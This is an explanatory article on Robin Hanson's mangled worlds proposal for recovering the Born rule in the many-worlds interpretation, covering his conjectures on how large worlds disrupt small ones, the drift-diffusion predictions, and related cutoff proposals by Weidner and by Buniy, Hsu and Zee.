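# Robin Hanson's Mangled Worlds Proposal for the Born Rule

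## The problem before 2001: counting worlds gives the wrong probabilities

Mangled worlds is a variant of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the view that every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own world. In *When Worlds Collide*, Hanson (2001) proposed that very large worlds disrupt, or "mangle", the observers in very small ones, and that counting the remaining worlds gives the probabilities physicists observe in experiments. If the proposal works, it removes a long-standing objection to many worlds without adding anything to quantum theory.

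Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, finished a first version of his mangled worlds paper in August 2001, and *Foundations of Physics* published it in July 2003. The problem it addresses is decades older.

### Amplitude, measure and the Born rule

Quantum mechanics describes a system by a state, and a state can be a sum of components. For a particle whose spin a detector will register as "up" or "down", the state before the measurement is

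$$|\psi\rangle = \alpha\,|\mathrm{up}\rangle + \beta\,|\mathrm{down}\rangle$$

The coefficients α and β are complex numbers called amplitudes. Because they are complex, the amplitudes of overlapping components can reinforce or cancel each other, which physicists call interference. A component's measure, *m*, is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. Hanson also calls this the component's size. The measures of all the components add up to one.

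Under the Born rule, which Max Born stated in 1926, an outcome's probability equals its share of the total measure. If |α|² = 0.7 and |β|² = 0.3, "up" has probability 0.7. Experimenters have confirmed the rule's consequences for a century, in some cases to 13 decimal places, as Adlam and Barandes (2026) note in *Against Many Worlds*. An interpretation that cannot recover the rule cannot account for most of the evidence for quantum mechanics.

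In textbook quantum mechanics, the state changes in two ways. Most of the time it follows the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic and linear. Linearity means that each component of a sum evolves exactly as it would alone, whatever its amplitude. During a measurement, however, the state jumps to one of its components, selected at random with the Born probabilities, and the others vanish.

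This second process has always been awkward because the formalism doesn't specify when the jump happens or which set of components it selects from. Detectors are also made of atoms, which should follow the Schrödinger equation like any other atoms, but applying that equation to the detector gives a different final state from applying the jump.

### Decoherence and Everett's proposal

Research on decoherence has cleared up part of this. When a detector registers "up", air molecules, stray photons and the detector's own atoms pick up different traces than when it registers "down". The two resulting states of the environment have almost no overlap, so interference between the two components, which depends on that overlap, becomes extremely weak. For a realistic room-temperature apparatus, this takes less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, according to *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability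 in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Sebens and Carroll, 2014).

Physicists usually track decoherence with a density matrix, a square table for the system alone. Its diagonal entries give the measures of the components, and its off-diagonal entries carry the interference between them. Decoherence shrinks the off-diagonal entries almost to nothing through ordinary linear evolution of the system together with its environment. This suggests when a measurement happens and which components it separates. But the textbook jump also deletes every diagonal entry except one, which decoherence never does, so both outcomes remain.

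Hugh Everett had already proposed, in 1957, to leave them there. In Everett's account the Schrödinger equation applies at all times and to everything, observers included. An ideal measurement by an observer *O* then looks like this:

$$(\alpha|\mathrm{up}\rangle + \beta|\mathrm{down}\rangle)\,|O\rangle \;\rightarrow\; \alpha\,|\mathrm{up}\rangle|O_{\mathrm{up}}\rangle + \beta\,|\mathrm{down}\rangle|O_{\mathrm{down}}\rangle$$

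The final state contains an observer who has recorded "up" and another who has recorded "down". Each has a definite memory and evolves from then on as if the other were absent. The component of the state containing each observer and their records is called a world, or branch. Saunders (2021) recounts in *The Everett Interpretation* that Everett could define a branch only in terms of measurements. Decoherence theory later supplied an account that also covers stars, rocks and the time before laboratories existed.

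Everett wanted the new theory to explain why observers' records follow the usual quantum statistics, but counting worlds doesn't generally give those statistics. Both worlds in the formula exist, and only their amplitudes differ in a way that bears on probability. If an outcome's probability is the fraction of worlds in which observers see it, "up" has probability one half, whatever the value of α.

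### One hundred measurements

A longer experiment shows how bad the mismatch is. Suppose an observer measures 100 particles in turn, each prepared so that "up" has measure 0.7. Every measurement doubles the number of worlds, so the experiment ends with 2¹⁰⁰ worlds (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), one for each possible sequence of results. A world in which the observer has recorded *M* ups has measure 0.7^M × 0.3^(100−M), and there are as many such worlds as there are ways to place *M* ups among 100 positions.

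| Ups recorded | Number of worlds | Measure of each | Total measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.000013 |
| 60 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 6.2 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.0085 |
| 70 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.087 |
| 80 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻²³ | 0.0076 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Worlds with 50 ups outnumber worlds with 70 by more than three thousand to one, but each 70-up world has about 23 million times the measure of a 50-up world, so nearly all the measure is in worlds with around 70 ups. The world with the largest measure is the only one with no downs.

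Counting worlds and applying the Born rule give very different probabilities. Only about 0.18% of the 2¹⁰⁰ sequences contain 65 or more ups, but the Born rule gives that result a probability of about 0.88. About 96% of the worlds have between 40 and 60 ups, a range to which the Born rule gives a probability of about 2%. The disagreement grows with more measurements. After 1,000 measurements, fewer than one world in 10²¹ has a frequency of ups of 0.65 or higher, while the Born probability of such a frequency exceeds 0.999.

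The result does not depend on the choice of 0.7. Hanson states more generally that when a measurement has *N* possible outcomes, the great majority of worlds show each outcome with a long-run frequency near 1/*N*. Counting worlds therefore agrees with experiment only when the outcomes have equal measures.

Many-worlds theorists knew long before Hanson that counting worlds gives the wrong probabilities. Neill Graham, who edited the standard 1973 collection on the interpretation with the physicist Bryce DeWitt, complained that the implications of measure are "completely contradicted by a simple count of the worlds involved". Graham tried to reconcile the count with the Born rule. He argued that a realistic instrument has a vast number of internal states, and that if it measures the relative frequency for a whole batch of particles at once, nearly all the resulting worlds will contain a reading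 close to the Born value.

In *Against Many-Worlds Interpretations* (1990), the physicist Adrian Kent found two faults in Graham's argument. First, Graham assumed a statistical distribution for the instrument's initial state that is natural only if quantum measure already governs probability, which is what he was trying to prove. Second, laboratories mostly record results one at a time, and in those experiments the count of worlds would have to give the right probabilities for each single measurement. The inner workings of the same spin detector would have to produce worlds in a two-to-one ratio for one preparation of the particle and in some other ratio for the next. Kent called this "patently absurd", and the objection is hard to answer.

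### Everett's limit and Hanson's reply

Everett weighted worlds by their measure instead of counting them. Consider the worlds whose recorded frequency differs from the Born frequency by more than some tolerance. For a Born frequency of 0.7 and a tolerance of 0.05, the total measure of these worlds is about 0.23 after 100 measurements and about 0.0005 after 1,000. As the number of measurements grows without limit, the total goes to zero for any tolerance, however small. Everett took this as the reason to disregard worlds with the wrong statistics.

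Hanson first objects that nobody ever reaches the limit, because the number of measurements is finite, and so is the number of decoherence events of every kind since the universe began. In a plain-language essay, also called *When Worlds Collide* (2003), he remarks that even a googolplex of events (a one followed by a googol of zeros) is infinitely short of infinity. At any finite stage, the off-frequency worlds have nonzero measure and vastly outnumber the others.

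That leaves their small size as the only reason to ignore them, but the theory seems to give size no role. By linearity, an ideally separated world of measure 10⁻³⁴ evolves just as a world of measure 0.5 does, so its observers remember their results, publish them and age normally. Kent had made a similar objection to Everett's axioms. He argued that because they don't define what measure means physically, even a sum of exactly zero would have no bearing on what anyone sees.

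Saunders argues in Everett's defense that Everett never meant to derive probability from the limit, only to show that quantum theory treats its exceptional cases as classical statistical mechanics does. Saunders adds that any sufficiently large universe contains people who see freak statistics, and that they are simply unlucky, like the few who have survived several lightning strikes. This answers the complaint that odd worlds exist at all, but it is a weaker reply to Hanson, because people struck repeatedly by lightning are a tiny minority by head count, while nearly all observers in Everett's universe see the "wrong" statistics.

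### The answers Hanson had before him

Several other repairs were on the table by the time Hanson's paper appeared.

The physicist David Deutsch, in 1999, and later the philosopher David Wallace used decision theory to argue that an agent who accepts certain axioms of rational choice, and who knows that a measurement will split the world, must weight the consequences of each outcome by that outcome's measure. The number of worlds does not affect these weights, because the axioms imply that a rational agent does not care about it.

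In 1988 the philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer proposed that each quantum state is associated with infinitely many minds, which Hanson describes as worlds. When a measurement is made, these divide among the outcomes in proportion to each outcome's measure. Hanson objects that the process that divides them is unknown and is not part of the Schrödinger equation.

Michael Weissman, a physicist at the University of Illinois, kept the counting but changed the dynamics. In Weissman's *Emergent measure-dependent probabilities from modified quantum dynamics without state-vector reduction* (1999), a nonlinear process makes large branches split into sub-branches until all of them have about the same measure. A branch with measure 2/3 then ends up with very nearly twice as many sub-branches as a branch with measure 1/3, so counting them gives the Born rule. There is no experimental evidence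 for the modified dynamics. Weissman still influenced Hanson considerably, and Hanson singles out his comments and encouragement in the paper's acknowledgements.

Hanson allowed that approaches with new physics might turn out to be right, but he thought it too early to adopt them. He required a finite number of worlds, probabilities equal to fractions of those worlds, ordinary decision theory, and the Schrödinger equation with nothing added. The reasoning is that a many-worlds theorist cannot freely choose a probability rule. If everything that happens is linear evolution, then apart from unknown initial or boundary conditions, every probability an experiment can check must be calculable from within the theory. These requirements also have a practical advantage, because any further assumptions concern how linear evolution behaves in familiar systems, and theorists can confirm or refute them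 by calculation.

Some philosophers reject the starting point. In *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, Baxter (2026) postulates that measure is probability and observes that theories with a real collapse postulate the same thing. Baxter regards treating all record sequences as equally likely as another choice of weights, one that does not follow from the existence of the sequences alone. I think this is correct, and it means that Hanson's counting rule is also an assumption. But a postulate cannot provide what Hanson wanted, a reason within the physics why observers should expect Born statistics. Whether worlds have a definite number is also disputed; *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) denies that they have even an approximate one.

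### A question about observers

Physicists in our world have tested the Born rule many times, and it has passed. But if the many-worlds interpretation is true, the rule failed the same tests in almost all of the worlds, by count, where people ran them. The puzzle in the 2003 essay is why we find ourselves in one of the very rare worlds where it passed.

Results that follow the Born rule are then evidence against the hypothesis that the observer's world is typical. Only about one in 25,000 worlds records 70 or more ups in the 100-particle experiment, so an observer who records 70 would reject that hypothesis under an ordinary significance test. The actual record of quantum experiments covers far more than 100 particles, which makes the evidence much stronger.

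Hanson used the same framing to explain why the decision-theoretic answer did not satisfy him. Even if our ancestors should have cared far more about our world than about the countless others, he argued, we should still be surprised to find ourselves in it. Advice on how to bet before a split does not explain what people find in their records afterwards. He thought appeals to symmetry, about which outcomes "should" be equally probable, avoided the question in much the same way.

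In the subtitle of his paper, Hanson asks whether quantum probability might come from "observer selection", which skews evidence when only some places contain anyone able to report on them. A survey of shipwreck survivors, for instance, will overstate how often people survive shipwrecks. If something destroyed the observers in most small worlds, or overwrote their memories, the worlds with failed tests could be as numerous as the count implies and still contribute almost nothing to what observers remember. This can't happen after an ideal measurement, because each world then evolves independently. But real decoherence is never quite complete, and Hanson looked for the selection effect in the interference that remains between worlds.

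## Hanson's 2003 argument: how large worlds disrupt small ones and what the survivors see

The interference that remains after decoherence is too weak to affect a large world, but it can be large compared with the amplitude of a small one. Hanson starts from that comparison, works out how many worlds there are of each size, and counts outcomes in the worlds that escape disruption. He makes four conjectures about how ordinary quantum systems behave, none of which he proves.

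### When the interference outweighs the small world

Take a large world *L* and a small world *s*, and write the density matrix for the pair on a scale where the large world's own entry is 1. If the small world's amplitude is δ times the large one's, its own entry is δ². The two off-diagonal entries, or cross terms, would have magnitude δ if there were no decoherence at all. Decoherence multiplies them by the coherence ε, a number between 0 and 1, so the entries have roughly these magnitudes:

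$$\begin{pmatrix} \rho_{LL} & \rho_{Ls} \\ \rho_{sL} & \rho_{ss} \end{pmatrix} \sim \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \epsilon\delta \\ \epsilon\delta & \delta^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose ε is 10⁻¹⁰. For a world with δ = 10⁻⁶, its own entry is 10⁻¹² and the cross terms are 10⁻¹⁶, so interference is a correction of one part in ten thousand. For a world with δ = 10⁻¹⁴, its own entry is 10⁻²⁸ and the cross terms are 10⁻²⁴, which is ten thousand times larger. The two are equal when δ = ε. In both examples the cross terms are negligible beside the large world's entry of 1, so the large world can seriously disrupt the small one but not vice versa.

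Small values of δ arise quickly. After the hundred spin measurements described earlier, a world with 50 ups has about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the amplitude of the world with 100 ups.

This is consistent with linearity, because the large component, evolving alone, can leak a little amplitude into the configurations that contain the small world's observers and records. If the leak exceeds the amplitude already there, most of what happens in those configurations comes from the large world. In *The Born Probabilities*, a blog post for general readers, Yudkowsky (2008) describes the result as a world too small to sustain its own chain of cause and effect.

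The Schrödinger equation shows where the cross terms enter. With the environment left out for simplicity, the small world's entry changes according to

$$i\hbar\,\dot\rho_{ss} = \left(H_{ss}\rho_{ss} - \rho_{ss}H_{ss}\right) + \left(H_{sL}\rho_{Ls} - \rho_{sL}H_{Ls}\right)$$

Here *H* is the Hamiltonian, the operator that drives all change in the equation. The first bracket describes how the small world would change by itself. The second contains the cross terms, multiplied by the parts of the Hamiltonian that link the two worlds. Comparing ε with δ therefore shows which entries of the density matrix are larger, but not how strongly the Hamiltonian links worlds whose observers remember different things. If that link is weak enough, even large cross terms won't disrupt the small world.

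### The two conjectures about mangling

Conjecture 1 is that the coherence ε between two worlds eventually falls more slowly than their relative size δ. Without this, mangling might never start, because decoherence usually begins as a rapid exponential decay, while δ typically falls more slowly, as the exponential of minus the square root of time. If the initial decay continued indefinitely, ε would stay below δ for typical pairs of worlds, and the small ones would not be mangled.

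Hanson's companion paper, *Drift-Diffusion in Mangled Worlds Quantum Mechanics* (2003), gave some reason to expect the decay to slow down. It notes that in the models physicists had solved by then, coherence typically leveled off at a small but nonzero value. Any such floor is eventually enough for large worlds to disrupt small ones, since world sizes keep spreading apart. More recently, *Shearing Off the Tree* (Strasberg and Schindler, 2023) used an equivalent 0-to-1 measure of coherence and found values near 1 for the non-Born branches of a toy model.

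In Conjecture 2, Hanson proposes that once the cross terms dominate a small world, the large world either destroys the observers there or turns them into observers who remember the large world's events. Either way, nobody is left who remembers the small world's measurement results. Mangling must also be fairly sudden and irreversible, because nobody finds records of a partly mangled past.

Hanson's account of what happens to a small world and its observers is the least developed part of the argument. He had still not worked out exactly what happens to a small world when McKee (2006) reported on the idea for *New Scientist* in *Is our universe about to be mangled?* The density matrix gives some reason to think that a very small world won't evolve independently. Going from there to a claim about brains and memories is a much larger step, which Hanson presents as plausible without calculating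 what happens to any particular observer.

### How far apart world sizes spread

Whether a world is in danger depends on how its size, or measure, compares with that of other worlds. Every decoherence event splits a world into several, and each new world receives a fraction of the old one's measure. After many events, a world's measure is a product of many fractions, so its logarithm is a sum of many terms. By the central limit theorem, such sums are approximately normally distributed, so the measures are approximately lognormal.

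Write *x* for the natural logarithm of a world's measure, its log size. The number of worlds per unit of log size is then

$$n(x) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(x-\tilde{x})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where x̃ is the median world size in log units and σ is the standard deviation. Half of all worlds are larger than x̃ and half are smaller. To see where the measure is, multiply by each world's measure, which is *eˣ*. Completing the square gives

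$$n(x)\,e^{x} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(x-\tilde{x}-\sigma^2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is another normal curve of the same width, but its center is σ² higher. That center is the median measure size, with half of the total measure in larger worlds and half in smaller ones.

Conjecture 3 is that a typical world has been through more than 10,000 decoherence events, that experimenters leave most of these out of their results, and that σ is above about 50. At σ = 50, the median measure size exceeds the median world size by 2,500 log units, a factor of about 10¹⁰⁸⁵. The median measure size is then 50 standard deviations above the middle of the distribution of worlds, and only about one world in 10⁵⁴⁵ is larger.

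Only uneven splits increase σ. When an event divides a world into equal halves, all the resulting worlds shrink by the same factor, so the spread of sizes doesn't change. An event that splits a world 70 to 30 adds about 0.15 to σ², so reaching σ = 50 takes about 16,600 such events.

### Why the survivors follow the Born rule

Suppose a measurement has an outcome that gives every parent world *G* child worlds, each with a fraction *F* of the parent's measure. The outcome's share of the total measure is *FG*, so *FG* is its Born probability. World counting would instead weight it by *G*.

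Now look only at worlds near some fixed size *m*, and suppose that in this neighborhood the density of worlds per unit of measure varies as *m* to the power α. Children of size *m* come from parents of size *m/F*. There are *G* of them per parent, and a range *dm* among the children corresponds to a range *dm/F* among the parents. The density of children at size *m* is therefore

$$G \times \frac{1}{F}\left(\frac{m}{F}\right)^{\alpha} = G\,F^{-\alpha-1}\,m^{\alpha}$$

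The number of worlds near a given size that show the outcome therefore scales as *G* × *F*^(−α−1), so how it varies with *F* depends on α.

At the median world size, the curve for *n(x)* peaks, so it is locally flat. Each unit of log size there contains the same number of worlds, so the density per unit of measure falls as 1/*m*, which gives α = −1. The factor of *F* then drops out and leaves *G*, which is ordinary world counting.

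The curve for measure peaks at the median measure size. At that peak, the number of worlds per unit of log size, multiplied by their measure, is locally constant, so the number per unit of log size falls as 1/*m* and the number per unit of measure falls as 1/*m*². α is therefore −2, and the number of worlds showing the outcome scales as *FG*, which is the Born rule, even though every world counts equally.

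Near the median measure size, worlds twice as large are half as common per unit of log size. An outcome that halves a world's measure can produce worlds of a given size only from parents twice as large. There are half as many of those parents, so the outcome produces half as many worlds of that size.

For the lognormal distribution, α changes steadily between the two medians and beyond them. Consider a measurement with one "up" world of measure 0.7 and one "down" world of measure 0.3 for each parent. The position of the cutoff, below which worlds are mangled, then determines how many of the survivors see "up":

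| Position of the cutoff in log size | α | Survivors scale as | Fraction seeing "up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median world size | −1 | *G* | 0.50 |
| Halfway between the medians | −1.5 | *G* × *F*^0.5 | 0.60 |
| Median measure size | −2 | *G* × *F* | 0.70 |
| Half as far again | −2.5 | *G* × *F*^1.5 | 0.78 |

Mangling alone therefore does not give the Born rule, as Hanson says in the plain-language essay. Discarding small worlds always shifts the count toward outcomes with more measure, but if the cutoff is in the wrong place, the shift is too small or too large.

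The cutoff doesn't have to be sharp. Suppose the fraction of worlds that escape mangling rises gradually with size over a transition region. If α is close to −2 throughout the region, the number of survivors from each slice is proportional to *FG*, so the total is too. A large σ keeps α nearly constant across the region. In the lognormal distribution, moving by *d* log units changes α by *d*/σ², so at σ = 50, α changes by only 0.04 across a transition region 100 log units wide.

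An exact count of worlds is unnecessary too. If a finer description divides every world into a thousand, each *G* grows by the same factor and the proportions don't change. Hanson compares this to entropy, which also counts states in a way that depends on the description physicists choose, but still gives robust predictions in thermodynamics. The comparison works as long as the finer description increases the count for every outcome by the same factor.

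### An example with 10,100 events

Hanson illustrates the argument with 100 measurements that an experimenter counts and 10,000 background events. Each of the 10,100 events splits a world into an "up" part with 0.7 of its measure and a "down" part with 0.3. A world's log size then depends only on its total number of ups. Worlds with the Born frequency, 7,070 ups, have a log size of −6170, or a measure of around 10⁻²⁶⁸⁰.

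If there is a sharp cutoff there, only worlds with at least 7,070 ups survive. Each extra up cuts the number of worlds by more than half, so most survivors are within a few ups of the minimum. The worlds with exactly 7,070 ups contain every possible arrangement of those ups among the 10,100 events, once each. Across these worlds, the 100 counted results vary just as if they were drawn at random from a pool with 70% ups. About 77% of the survivors record between 65 and 75 ups in their 100 counted results, in agreement with the Born rule.

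Hanson finds that the cutoff can lie anywhere from −6384 to −5956, a factor of more than 10¹⁸⁵ in measure, and most survivors will still have recorded frequencies between 0.65 and 0.75. Direct calculation gives the share at each end of this range, and at the median world size for comparison:

| Log size at the cutoff | Share of ups among all events in typical survivors | Survivors with 65 to 75 ups in the 100 counted |
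|---|---|---|
| −5956 | 72.5% | about 71% |
| −6170 | 70% | about 77% |
| −6384 | 67.5% | about 70% |
| −7881 | about 50% | about 0.2% |

The argument depends on the background events. If the 100 counted measurements were the only events and the cutoff were at 70 ups, no survivor would remember fewer than 70 ups, and about 59% would remember exactly 70. The Born rule gives a probability of 0.45 for fewer than 70 and 0.09 for exactly 70. Background events remove the artificial edge at 70, because a run of downs in the experiment reduces a world's size only slightly compared with the variation in size that the background events already produce.

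Hanson's range for the cutoff spans a factor of 10¹⁸⁵, but the distribution of world sizes is much wider. The median world has a log size near −7881, about 1,500 log units below the bottom of the range, or a further factor of 10⁶⁵⁰. The cutoff has to be close to the median measure size, within about one eighth of the distance between that size and the median world size. Adding events doesn't relax this requirement, since the range and the distance grow together.

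The example also shows the limits of the lognormal formula. Its σ is about 39, below the 50 of conjecture 3, and subtracting σ² from −6170 puts the median world at about −7692 instead of −7881. The central limit theorem is accurate near the middle of a distribution, but the two medians here are about 40 standard deviations apart. The error does not affect the value α = −2, which depends only on where the measure peaks. In *Unified Quantum Dynamics*, a recent version of the same threshold argument, Weidner (2025) criticizes Hanson for assuming a continuous process without studying the underlying discrete splits.

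### The conjecture that carries the result

Conjecture 4 is that the transition region lies near the median measure size and is in the same place for every outcome of the experiment. If this is true, counting worlds gives the Born rule. Conjectures 1 and 2 give reasons to expect some kind of cutoff, and conjecture 3 makes the distribution broad enough for a blurred or slightly misplaced cutoff to work, but none of the three shows that the cutoff is where the derivation needs it.

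Hanson expects the cutoff there because large worlds mangle small ones by virtue of their measure, which should put the cutoff near the worlds that hold most of the measure. He says it is "not crazy to expect a cutoff near this position", which is about as strong a claim as the argument supports.

The argument depends just as much on the cutoff being the same for every outcome. Near the median measure size, the number of worlds above a cutoff is inversely proportional to the cutoff. If worlds with a less probable outcome faced a cutoff lower by the same factor *F* as their measure, they would regain exactly the factor of *F* they lost to mangling, and the count would return to *G*. Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, considers this uniformity a highly dubious assumption. Hanson needs worlds with different results to be at risk of mangling by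 the same population of large worlds, including those where the experiment came out differently.

Weidner instead gets the position of the threshold from a self-consistency condition on the branching process. But in that theory, branches below the threshold disappear from the quantum state, which requires a modified Schrödinger equation. Hanson's mangled worlds continue to exist, and he wants to use only the standard equation.

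A rough estimate shows what that would take in the 10,100-event example. A world at the bottom of Hanson's range and a single large world at the median measure size differ in log size by 214. Since δ is a ratio of amplitudes, it is *e*⁻¹⁰⁷, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷. If the coherence between the two worlds were much lower than this, the large world could not mangle the small one, and the cutoff would fall below the range that gives Born statistics. Larger worlds, or many worlds acting together, could raise the cutoff again. Hanson left the matter to "further theoretical analysis of familiar quantum systems".

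## Calculations from 2003 to 2026: the size cutoff and the decoherence of small worlds

In the 2003 argument, Hanson compares world sizes with a cutoff at a single moment. In the companion paper, published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A* in 2006, he follows the worlds over time and calculates how closely the survivors match the Born rule. This calculation assumes the cutoff. Much more recently, physicists have simulated small quantum systems to see which of their components keep interfering.

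### Why mangling should be sudden and permanent

Hanson assumes that mangling is sudden, irreversible and global. He assumes it is sudden because the number of worlds falls so steeply with size near the median measure size that most unmangled worlds must be in or just above the transition region. If mangling were gradual, most observers would live in partly mangled worlds and would presumably notice.

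The irreversibility of mangling matters because worlds can move in both directions relative to the cutoff. A world's measure never grows, but the cutoff also falls, so a world that keeps getting the larger share of each split can rise relative to it. If mangling were reversible, most unmangled worlds would have been mangled in the past, and Hanson notes that unmangling would have to erase all records of that mangling.

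If mangled worlds stay mangled, the transition region differs from the "mangling region", the range of sizes at which mangling happens. Some worlds become mangled and later rise well above the mangling region, so the transition region has to extend higher. Michael Weissman pointed this out to Hanson.

Whether mangling is global or local determines how far the predictions depart from the Born rule. Mangling is global if a large world can mangle a small one however long ago the two split, so that a single cutoff applies everywhere. It is local if worlds mainly mangle others that split from them recently.

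### Drift, diffusion and removal

In Hanson's model, the log size of a typical world falls at a rate *v*, and the variance of log size grows at a rate *w*. For 70/30 splits, *v* is about 0.76 per event and *w* is about 0.15. The log of the median measure size falls more slowly, at *v* − *w*. The cutoff stays just below the median measure size, and any world that reaches the cutoff is permanently removed from the count.

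Let *y* be a world's distance above the cutoff in log units. The world falls at *v* and the cutoff at *v* − *w*, so on average the gap closes at a rate *w*, the same as the rate at which variance grows. Leaving aside the overall growth in the number of worlds, the density of unmangled worlds then obeys

$$\frac{\partial n}{\partial t} = w\,\frac{\partial n}{\partial y} + \frac{w}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 n}{\partial y^2}, \qquad n(0,t) = 0$$

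The first term carries worlds toward the cutoff, the second spreads them out, and the boundary condition removes those that arrive. From the solution, a world at distance *y* eventually leaves unmangled descendants in proportion to

$$y\,e^{y}$$

Since *eʸ* is the world's measure divided by the measure at the cutoff, the number of descendants is nearly proportional to measure. The extra factor of *y* makes the number grow slightly faster than measure. For a world 100 log units above the cutoff, halving its measure divides its surviving descendants by 2.014 instead of 2.

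### How far the predictions miss the Born rule

To get a prediction for an experiment, Hanson averages over all the worlds the experimenter might be in. If uncounted background events have built up a variance of *w t*₁ by the time of the measurement, the number of unmangled worlds at log distance *y* from the cutoff is proportional to *y e*⁻ʸ exp(−*y*²/2*w t*₁), so most are within a few log units of it. Weighting each world by its number of eventual descendants cancels the factor *e*⁻ʸ and leaves *y*² exp(−*y*²/2*w t*₁), which peaks at *y* = √(2*w t*₁).

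With a variance of 2,500, that peak is about 71 log units above the cutoff. Unmangled worlds are most numerous near the cutoff, but each of those leaves relatively few descendants. Most of the long-run count comes from worlds far above the cutoff. At that distance, a measurement that cuts a world's measure to a half or a third barely changes the extra factor of *y*, so the number of descendants stays nearly proportional to measure.

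For an outcome that produces *G* worlds per parent, each with a fraction *F* of the parent's measure, the total is

$$\text{survivors} \;\propto\; FG\;\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{-\ln F}{\sqrt{2\,w t_1}}\right)$$

*FG* is the Born probability, as in the earlier argument. The complementary error function, erfc, equals 1 at zero and falls toward 0 as its argument grows, so it acts as a correction factor. For a 70/30 measurement with one child world per outcome, the formula gives:

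| Variance from uncounted events | Correction for "up" | Correction for "down" | Survivors seeing "up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.9943 | 0.9808 | 0.7029 |
| 250,000 | 0.9994 | 0.9981 | 0.7003 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.999997 | 0.999990 | 0.7000014 |

In the last row, the odds of "up" against "down" are about 7 parts in a million higher than the Born rule gives. The deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the variance, so each extra decimal place of agreement requires a hundred times as many background events.

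If mangling is global, the relevant events may go back to the early universe. Hanson suggests there might be 10¹⁰, 10¹⁰⁰ or even more of them. With 10¹⁰⁰ events, the deviation would be far too small to measure. If mangling is local, the variance comes from a much smaller family of worlds, and the deviation could be large enough to measure.

An experiment with 200,000 trials could detect a shift from 0.700 to 0.703, since its standard error would be about 0.001. Experimenters would have to use uneven outcomes, because the correction cancels for an even split with one world per outcome. They would also have to set the amplitudes without using the Born rule to calibrate the apparatus. Hanson leaves open the possibility of detectable deviations but does not compare the formula with any data. Whether existing precision tests rule out a variance as low as 2,500 is an open question.

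The correction also depends on *F* alone, so it varies with how finely an outcome divides into worlds. If two outcomes each have Born probability 0.5, but one is a single world and the other is a thousand equal worlds, then at a variance of 2,500 about 53% of survivors see the first and 47% see the second. A local version of the theory would therefore predict that two results with equal Born probability occur at different rates if one of them triggers more branching in the detector.

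These figures apply to records that have lasted a long time. Immediately after the measurement, the number of unmangled worlds is proportional to *FG*(1 − ln *F*), and only about 59% of them have recorded "up". Hanson accepts that the Born rule may fail briefly in worlds about to be mangled, but argues that this is consistent with observation because the evidence for the rule consists of long-standing records. This defense is reasonable if background events are so frequent that the discrepancy disappears before anyone can read the detector, but less convincing if the variance builds up slowly.

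### Deleting small branches instead

Weidner's model has nearly the same mathematics, but it deletes branches below the threshold instead of leaving them mangled. It is motivated by the possibility that nature is fundamentally discrete. Amplitudes would then have limited precision, and very small ones would vanish, much as a computer rounds tiny numbers to zero. Lev Vaidman has warned that such cutoffs might permit faster-than-light signals.

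Buniy, Hsu and Zee (2006) had already proposed something similar in *Discreteness and the origin of probability in quantum mechanics*, where they thank Hanson for getting Hsu interested in the topic. They argue that quantum gravity may make the space of quantum states discrete, so that sufficiently small components of a state can be dropped. In their example, the discreteness scale is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and a world has been through 10¹⁶⁰ events. The remaining worlds can then deviate from the Born frequency by about ten standard deviations, which experimenters could detect only by measuring more than about 10¹⁵⁸ outcomes.

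However, Buniy and colleagues add up the measure of all the off-frequency worlds and discard the whole group if the total falls below a threshold. Applying the same threshold to each world separately would also delete the worlds with Born frequencies, because after 10¹⁶⁰ events the measure of every typical world is far below any such threshold. In a later version of the proposal, *Discrete Hilbert Space, the Born Rule, and Quantum Gravity* (2020), histories of very small norm never arise. The paper accepts that this slightly violates unitarity, the property of quantum evolution that conserves total measure.

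Weidner avoids deleting every branch by letting the threshold fall exponentially. Recovering the Born rule then depends on how fast it falls. Hanson ties the cutoff to the median of the total measure, including mangled worlds, arguing that measure causes the mangling. Weidner uses only the branches that still exist and sets the threshold at a small fraction κ of their average measure.

Suppose the number of surviving branches per unit of log size falls as *e*⁻ᵇʸ at a log size *y* above the threshold. The average measure is then *b*/(*b* − 1) times the threshold, so an average far above the threshold requires *b* to be close to 1. The number of descendants a branch leaves grows as its measure to the power of the same *b*, which gives the Born rule when *b* = 1. Weidner obtains *b* = 1/(1 − κ), which approaches 1 as κ becomes small.

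Weidner's solution leaves out the factor of *y* that appears in Hanson's. With that factor restored, the steady-state distribution is *y e*⁻ᵇʸ and *b* becomes 1/(1 − √κ). As κ approaches 0, *b* still approaches 1, but much more slowly. At κ = 10⁻⁶, *b* is about 1.001 instead of 1.000001.

When *b* = 1, Weidner's threshold falls at the same rate as Hanson's median measure size, so the two arguments agree about where the cutoff has to be. Weidner's formula for discrete splits understates this agreement because it relies on a normal approximation far out in the tail. For branches that divide into fractions of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, the formula gives a threshold that shrinks to 0.372 of its value at each step. An exact calculation gives *b* ≈ 1.15 for that threshold. It gives *b* = 1 for a threshold that shrinks to 0.364 of its value per step, which is exactly how fast the median measure size falls.

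Neither argument derives the cutoff from the Schrödinger equation. Hanson gives a physical reason for where the cutoff lies but does not calculate the mangling itself. Weidner's calculation is consistent, but it starts from a rule chosen partly for its simplicity, and nothing in the model explains why κ should be tiny. Weidner describes this part as a proof of concept.

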